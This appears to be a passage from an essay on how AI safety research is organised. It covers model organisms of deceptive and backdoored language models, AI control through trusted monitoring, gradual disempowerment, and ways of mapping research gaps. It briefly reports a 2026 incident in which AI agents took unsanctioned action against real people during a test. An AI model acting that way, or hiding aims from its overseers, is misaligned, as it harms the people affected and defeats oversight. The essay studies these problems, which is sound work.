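Still, multi-agent work was clearly attracting more interest by 2026. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had rated it highly, and Google DeepMind and its partners put up $10 million. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that the subject would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, and that seems to have happened. They also expected uncertainty about who is to blame to remain an obstacle, and the taxonomy doesn't remove it.

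### Method, money or incident?

The order of events was different in each case, and two further categories from the baseline make useful comparisons.

| Area | What came first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | A method, developed mainly at Anthropic | A surprising result in 2025, then shared collections of models |
| Multi-agent safety | An incident in 2010 | Test environments from 2021, a taxonomy and a new heading in 2025, a larger funding call in 2026 |
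| Control | A method, from researchers outside the companies | 22 outputs in the 2025 Shallow Review |
| Safety by design | Ideas and, for one branch, £59 million of public money | 5 outputs on that branch in the 2025 Shallow Review |

Work on AI control fits the idea that researchers return to a neglected problem once someone finds a method. It began with a paper that set out concrete procedures, such as having a weaker but trusted model check the code that a stronger one writes. Researchers can test such procedures without first solving misalignment. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising.

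Safety by design has funding but lacks an easy method. The British government is supporting Safeguarded AI, the programme built on davidad's proposal, with £59 million. Arb Research found five outputs for this kind of work, compared with 44 for sparse coding, the branch of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders. But proofs about powerful AI systems are hard to produce, and a large programme may take years before it has much to publish, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on this evidence.

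Delaney and colleagues also classify agent foundations as safety by design. This research tries to give concepts like agency and optimisation exact mathematical definitions. By Silva's count, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight, but subjects with quicker experiments grew much faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from it because the institute no longer expected significant results in time.

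In these four areas, having a method that researchers could try right away seems to have mattered more than money or a dramatic incident. The Flash Crash by itself led to very little AI safety research for a decade. But four cases are too few to support a general rule, and the order of events doesn't prove causation.

More capable models may also explain much of the growth. Nobody could have studied sophisticated deception in the language models of 2019, even with a method. Few people worried about what thousands of language-model agents would do together until those agents became useful. If capability was the main cause, funding a method five years early might have achieved little.

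### How much of the original problem comes back?

The original fear about deception was that a capable model would develop an aim during training and hide it from everyone. In a typical model organism, researchers choose the aim and train the model to hide it. The result is an imitation of the original problem, and several studies have found that such imitations can be poor.

Training a model on a narrow subject can leave signs of the training in its internal activity, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines in 33 model organisms. A researcher who compares such a model's activity with the original's may be able to tell what the training was about, even on unrelated text. An interpretability tool could therefore do well on these models and fail on one whose bad aims developed gradually during ordinary training.

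Poor copies can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that each followed a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. Training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no". One model gave no explanation when asked for one, which made its rule harder to discover. On a test of how natural their written reasoning looked, the 80 models scored less than half as well as the original model.

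Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler technique. One interpretability tool, which reads a model's intermediate activity as words, improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from another collection. All 11 earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had checked that the planted behaviour was present, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

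These flaws can be fixed, and Wang and colleagues recommend several ways, such as blending the altered model's weights with the original's. It is harder to tell whether a well-made copy resembles a naturally deceptive model, because nobody has a confirmed example of one to compare it with. Arb Research records a related criticism that the scenarios in deception tests are "artificial and contrived", so a model may only be playing along.

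Emergent misalignment comes closer to the original problem because researchers don't train for the broad misbehaviour, although they do choose the narrow training that sets it off. The failures in AuditBench are informative even if its models are imperfect, because if a search misses planted secrets, developers shouldn't rely on it to rule out secrets in their own models.

Multi-agent research has a similar problem. A simulated lake has a few agents, fixed rules and a clear measure of disaster, while a real economy has none of these and its agents can invent new ways to trade or cheat. Work on simulated lakes may help with cooperation among small groups long before anyone knows whether it helps with millions of agents from rival companies.

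### Gradual disempowerment

Some problems get attention even though no one has found a method for working on them. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues, including David Krueger, published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they can't ignore the public for long. If AI does most of the work and indirectly pays most of the taxes, these institutions will need people less and may gradually stop serving them. Competition would make each step toward replacing people with AI hard to refuse. The effects could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could lobby for laws that weaken workers further.

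Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also call for research on how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. But they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

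A model organism can't reproduce this problem, because the flaw isn't in any single model. Researchers could simulate a society in which AI agents slowly replace workers, but they would have to decide in advance how the simulated voters and governments respond, which is most of what they want to find out.

The closest match in the Shallow Review is probably the agenda "Aligning what?", which treats institutions, economies and cultures as possible targets of alignment. It has 13 outputs, the most of any agenda under the multi-agent heading. These are mostly part of a growing literature on how to think about the problem, but someone who saw only the count could easily conclude that the problem now has a method.

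Better evidence might come from political scientists, who have long studied governments that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Comparing these countries could show how quickly a government stops listening to its citizens when it no longer needs their money, and which institutions slow this down. But oil states still need people for many other things, so even a good study would cover only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

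## Can another way of sorting avoid the blind spots?

Method lists tend to leave out gradual disempowerment, and a risk list can include it without helping anyone work on it. People have organised safety work in at least six other ways. Harm from interactions among AI agents that belong to many different companies is a smaller problem of the same kind as gradual disempowerment, and it makes a good test for all of these approaches.

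In an invented example, ten companies each run an agent that trades shares. Each agent sells when a share price falls 3% within a minute, and each sale pushes the price down by about another percentage point. A company that tests its agent alone sees a 3% fall become a 4% fall. In the real market, all ten agents sell and the fall reaches 13%, even though no agent has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

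### Sorting by stage of work

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research by when it helps. Assessment research measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring the finished system and intervening when something goes wrong. A committee that included Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio wrote the draft, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025.

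Sorting by stage leaves room for research that isn't about a specific harm. Forecasting fits under assessment, as does metrology, the science of measurement, which AI testing needs because its results are often imprecise and hard to repeat. Sorting by stage also shows where work on a risk stops too early. If a developer had 20 tests for help with cyberattacks but no way to watch for attacks after release, the gap would show up in the control stage.

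The boundaries depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, and to control if it is a separate check on it. The drafters use this example, though the caption to their diagram seems to give the wrong area numbers for it.

The trading agents would come up in at least four places. The part on assessment mentions risks that emerge when several AI systems and people interact. The part on development calls for testing in multi-agent settings, since a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. The part on control covers ways to verify agents' identities and log their actions, and has a separate paragraph on making society more resilient. The problem is covered, but a funder would have to add up pieces from all three areas to see how much work it gets.

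The document covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, not policy research, although the drafters stress that technical solutions won't be enough. It has no heading for competition between developers or for rules that would stop ten companies from using the same selling threshold.

The next edition, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), adds societal resilience as a fourth area, with a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. A companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its principles. This is an improvement, but societal resilience isn't a stage in the life of an AI system, so the new edition no longer sorts only by stage.

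### From one model to a whole society

A commenter on the 2023 Shallow Review proposed sorting research by the size of the system and when the intervention happens. The sizes are a single AI system, a person working with an AI, a group of AIs, an AI company, and the whole society and economy of people and AIs. The stages are design, training, deployment and "evolutionary time", which covers incentives, governance and AI's effects on society and psychology. The commenter thought almost all of the 20 combinations were interesting and some were severely under-explored.

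The row for AI companies is especially useful because it has a place, in the evolutionary time column, for commercial pressure to shorten testing. The Shallow Review has no category for that pressure.

The trading agents fit best in the row for society and the economy, and each column suggests a way to deal with them. At design time, researchers could use game theory to work out how agents should respond to one another. At training time, a company could train its agent alongside imitations of its rivals' agents. At deployment, somebody could monitor the market for many agents acting at once, and over a longer period a regulator could change the rules of trading. These ideas would be harder to think of under a single heading such as "multi-agent risk".

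But the table doesn't show what the harm is. A market crash, a monopoly and gradual disempowerment would all go in the row for society. Protection against jailbreaks and protection against theft of a model's weights would both go in the cell for a single system at deployment. A cell could therefore contain plenty of research but none on the harm a funder cares about.

### Risks and remedies side by side

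*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists dangers and responses in one catalogue for people who draft safety standards. It defines a "risk source" as anything that could give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with something else, and a "risk management measure" as anything designed to lower a risk. Both appear under the same headings, which run from model development through evaluation and deployment to effects on society.

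Someone who looks up a danger may therefore find possible responses nearby. The ways a measure can fail may also count as risk sources. The catalogue labels measures still at the research stage "experimental", so a reader can tell whether a danger has an established remedy or only an experimental one.

However, the catalogue links risk sources to measures only loosely. Each entry has a type, a title and a description, but no separate field matching a source to its measures. Gipiškis and colleagues also mostly left out measures that certain international standards already describe, so a reader who finds no measure for a source would have to check those standards before calling it neglected. The researchers offer the catalogue as a checklist, warn that it isn't exhaustive, and don't intend its categories as a taxonomy.

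None of the catalogue's headings is about interactions between agents. The section on agency covers goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion, which are all things a single system can have or do. An entry on the trading agents might go under financial impacts, near the end of the catalogue. An engineer using the headings to check one agent before release could finish the section on agency without thinking about other companies' agents.

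### How one institute divides its staff

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. In May 2025, its *Our Research Agenda* divided most of its work between teams that study risks and teams that develop solutions. Two months earlier, AISI had said that its safeguards team would counter misuse, while its control and alignment teams would counter loss of control. The two documents can be combined into a small cross-table.

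| Risk area in 2025 | Matching solutions team |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Safeguards |
| Misuse of scientific abilities | Safeguards |
| Criminal misuse | Safeguards |
| Autonomous systems | Control and alignment |
| Human influence | None |
| Societal resilience | None |

AISI's risk teams could also work on remedies, including for risks marked "None". The societal resilience team planned to develop practical measures with outside experts once it understood the risks better. Still, when a risk has a solutions team, finding remedies for it is somebody's main job.

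The trading agents fell under societal resilience, a new activity that year. The team's examples of large-scale risks included market instability caused by interacting agents, and in a separate post UK AISI named financial services as a sector where such failures were a particular concern. So the problem was included among the risks but had no matching solutions team. Of the six approaches, this one makes that kind of gap easiest to see, at least for an organisation small enough to list all its teams on one page.

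The division has since become less tidy. By September 2026, UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* was recruiting for a Red Team with sub-teams for alignment, misuse and control. Red-teaming is a method, misuse is a risk, and control is a family of methods. All three sub-teams look for weaknesses, either in models or in the measures meant to restrain them. Among other adverts from 2026, UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* mentions a Model Transparency team, named after a method, and UK AISI's *Research Engineer* describes a Societal Impacts team in terms of risks. UK AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* combined both sides in one role, and noted that risk models for AI agents were far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological weapons.

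There are practical reasons to mix the two. UK AISI's *Blog* describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI later investigated it as a failure of alignment. The test examined what a model could do for an attacker, but the problem was that the agents acted without permission. Staff who work on only one of these issues could easily miss the other. The drawback of the newer arrangement is that outsiders can no longer tell from the team names which risks have people working on remedies.

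### One problem, many disciplines

UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that starts from a problem and asks researchers in different disciplines what they could contribute. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges, which are to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try, and to design systems that don't try in the first place. The programme invites ideas from fields such as cryptography, economics and computational complexity theory, and offers up to £1 million per project.

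The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and by February 2026 the programme had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Inviting applications from other fields is sensible when the missing method may already exist in one of them. An economist, for example, can apply without first learning interpretability. But the number of applications doesn't show how many came from people new to AI safety, or whether their methods will work.

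The organisers' expertise also affects what outsiders see. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, they acknowledge that many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate, and that they cover other areas in less detail. This isn't surprising, since AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped to introduce debate as a safety technique. The organisers say they will also consider projects on problems they haven't outlined, which partly makes up for the uneven coverage.

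For the trading agents, the most promising part is UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which asks for incentives and mechanisms that lead strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant would gain by changing its behaviour alone. An economist could study whether a fee or delay would make it unprofitable for all ten agents to sell at once. But the programme covers risks from misaligned systems, and these agents do exactly what their owners intended. The applicant would have to argue that the market as a whole is misaligned, or choose an example with at least one misaligned agent.

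A call for proposals also lasts only as long as the funder keeps running it. UK AISI later announced on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. When a programme closes, people who share a method can carry on through their journals and conferences, but those brought together only by a problem may go back to their own departments.

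### Arguing backwards from safety

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Its author breaks that conclusion into smaller and smaller claims until there is evidence for each one, and any claim without good evidence is a gap.

In one example, UK AISI sketched an argument that a company could safely use an AI agent internally without the agent leaking sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims:

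- The people attacking the system in tests have brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The control measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
- The developers have been cautious in estimating the real chance of a leak from the test results.

If nobody can support the claim about real use, the developers have found a research problem, whether or not anyone has a method for it. This is a big advantage over a list of methods. The developers also know why the gap matters and have some idea of what would fill it, which a risk list often doesn't explain.

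AISI has used safety cases to divide up research in this way. While working on an argument based on scalable oversight, its researchers found that it lacked a way to identify the situations that would make a model behave maliciously. Interpretability researchers can work on that problem without reverse-engineering a whole network. Meanwhile, oversight researchers can work on the rest of the argument, assuming that someone will solve it.

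Safety cases can also affect decisions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) points out that if a convincing case for deploying a system is hard to make, people have an agreed reason to stop. A test score alone doesn't determine what they should do.

The trading agents expose a weakness in safety cases, which normally cover one system each. Each of the ten companies could correctly show that its own agent adds only one percentage point to a fall in prices. A company would discover the problem only if its safety case had to include a claim such as "other companies' agents will not sell at the same moment", which it couldn't support because it can't inspect its rivals' agents. The Singapore drafters think a safety case should consider how a system interacts with the outside world, so a careful author might include such a claim, but a careless one could leave it out and still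 produce an argument that looks complete.

An exchange or a regulator could write a safety case for the whole market instead. It would focus on the interaction, but whoever wrote it would need information from all ten companies and some power to act on that information.

### Rows that nobody drew

All six approaches depend on someone having thought of the right categories or claims. If a table had no row for society, for example, the lack of research on the trading agents wouldn't appear in it, even as a zero.

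Adding categories helps less than one might expect. Crossing the commenter's five sizes and four times with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository would give 480 cells. If each of the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review filled two cells, at least 340 would be empty. Many of the empty cells would be combinations that make little sense, so readers would struggle to find the few gaps that mattered.

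A residual category, such as "miscellaneous", is one of the few places where readers can see that a taxonomy is missing a category. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that a lot of the most interesting work ended up there, "suggesting that our taxonomy isn't right, or that tree data structures aren't". Because a tree gives each item exactly one place, work can land in "miscellaneous" either because it fits nowhere or because it fits in several places. Work that fits nowhere needs a new heading, but that won't help much with work that fits in several places, for which tags like those in the 2025 edition would be better.

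The size of a residual category is a poor guide to whether a list is working. Only 2% of the mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected fitted no category, but safety culture was among them. A list can also have few leftovers because its headings are so broad that nearly anything fits. It is more worrying if good work keeps ending up in the residual category, or if the items there start to resemble one another. If four of ten leftovers one year and nine of 15 the next were about agents from different companies, the editors would have a good reason to add a heading.

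Organisations can have residual categories for people, too. UK AISI has advertised for researchers who have ideas about understanding misbehaviour in future AI agents but feel those ideas fit none of its current workstreams. This is an easy way to learn about missing categories, especially if someone keeps a record of rejected proposals. But the advert is for people who already have an approach. A residual category collects work that exists or that somebody has proposed, so a problem nobody knows how to start on won't appear there either.

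### The cost of keeping a map up to date

Even a good table goes out of date. The 2024 Shallow Review took about an hour per entry, and its reviewers warned that they were specialists in almost none of the subjects. Its rough staffing estimates ranged from more than 1,000 people on "iterative alignment" to between one and ten on several interpretability projects. The reviewers also wanted to show funders how much money each agenda had already received, but found this hard.

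A cross-table needs many more judgements. Checking 70 agendas against 24 kinds of risk takes 1,680 decisions. At five minutes each, that is 140 hours before a second person checks any of them. A large funder could easily pay for this every year, but it is a lot to ask of a few people working in their spare time.

Public information can also be misleading. The newest general research agenda on AISI's blog is from May 2025, so someone mapping the research would have to read job adverts to learn that the teams had changed. According to one page about the Alignment Project, applications were expected to reopen in summer 2026, but according to another, a similar programme that year was unlikely. A blog post from May 2025 presents an example safety case under the label "Red Team", but the "Safety Cases" label last appears in February 2025, so a reader relying on the labels might think AISI had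 dropped the subject.

Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anybody had mapped AI safety organisations to the failures they work on, such as misuse or gradual disempowerment. They wanted to show funders which threats had little coverage, and suggested combining the MIT repository with an existing list of organisations. Nobody replied. A single unanswered post is weak evidence, since few people may have seen it, but it's easy to see why nobody volunteered, because whoever made the map would have to keep correcting it for years, while everyone who funds or joins the field would benefit.

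Grantmakers could do this more easily, because they already collect descriptions of the work. They could ask each applicant to name the risk, the method and the stage of work, and to add anything the form doesn't cover. Applicants would have a reason to list too many risks, so someone would need to check a sample of the answers. The answers would also cover only applicants, so they would miss, for example, a company that had quietly stopped testing its trading agent against other agents.
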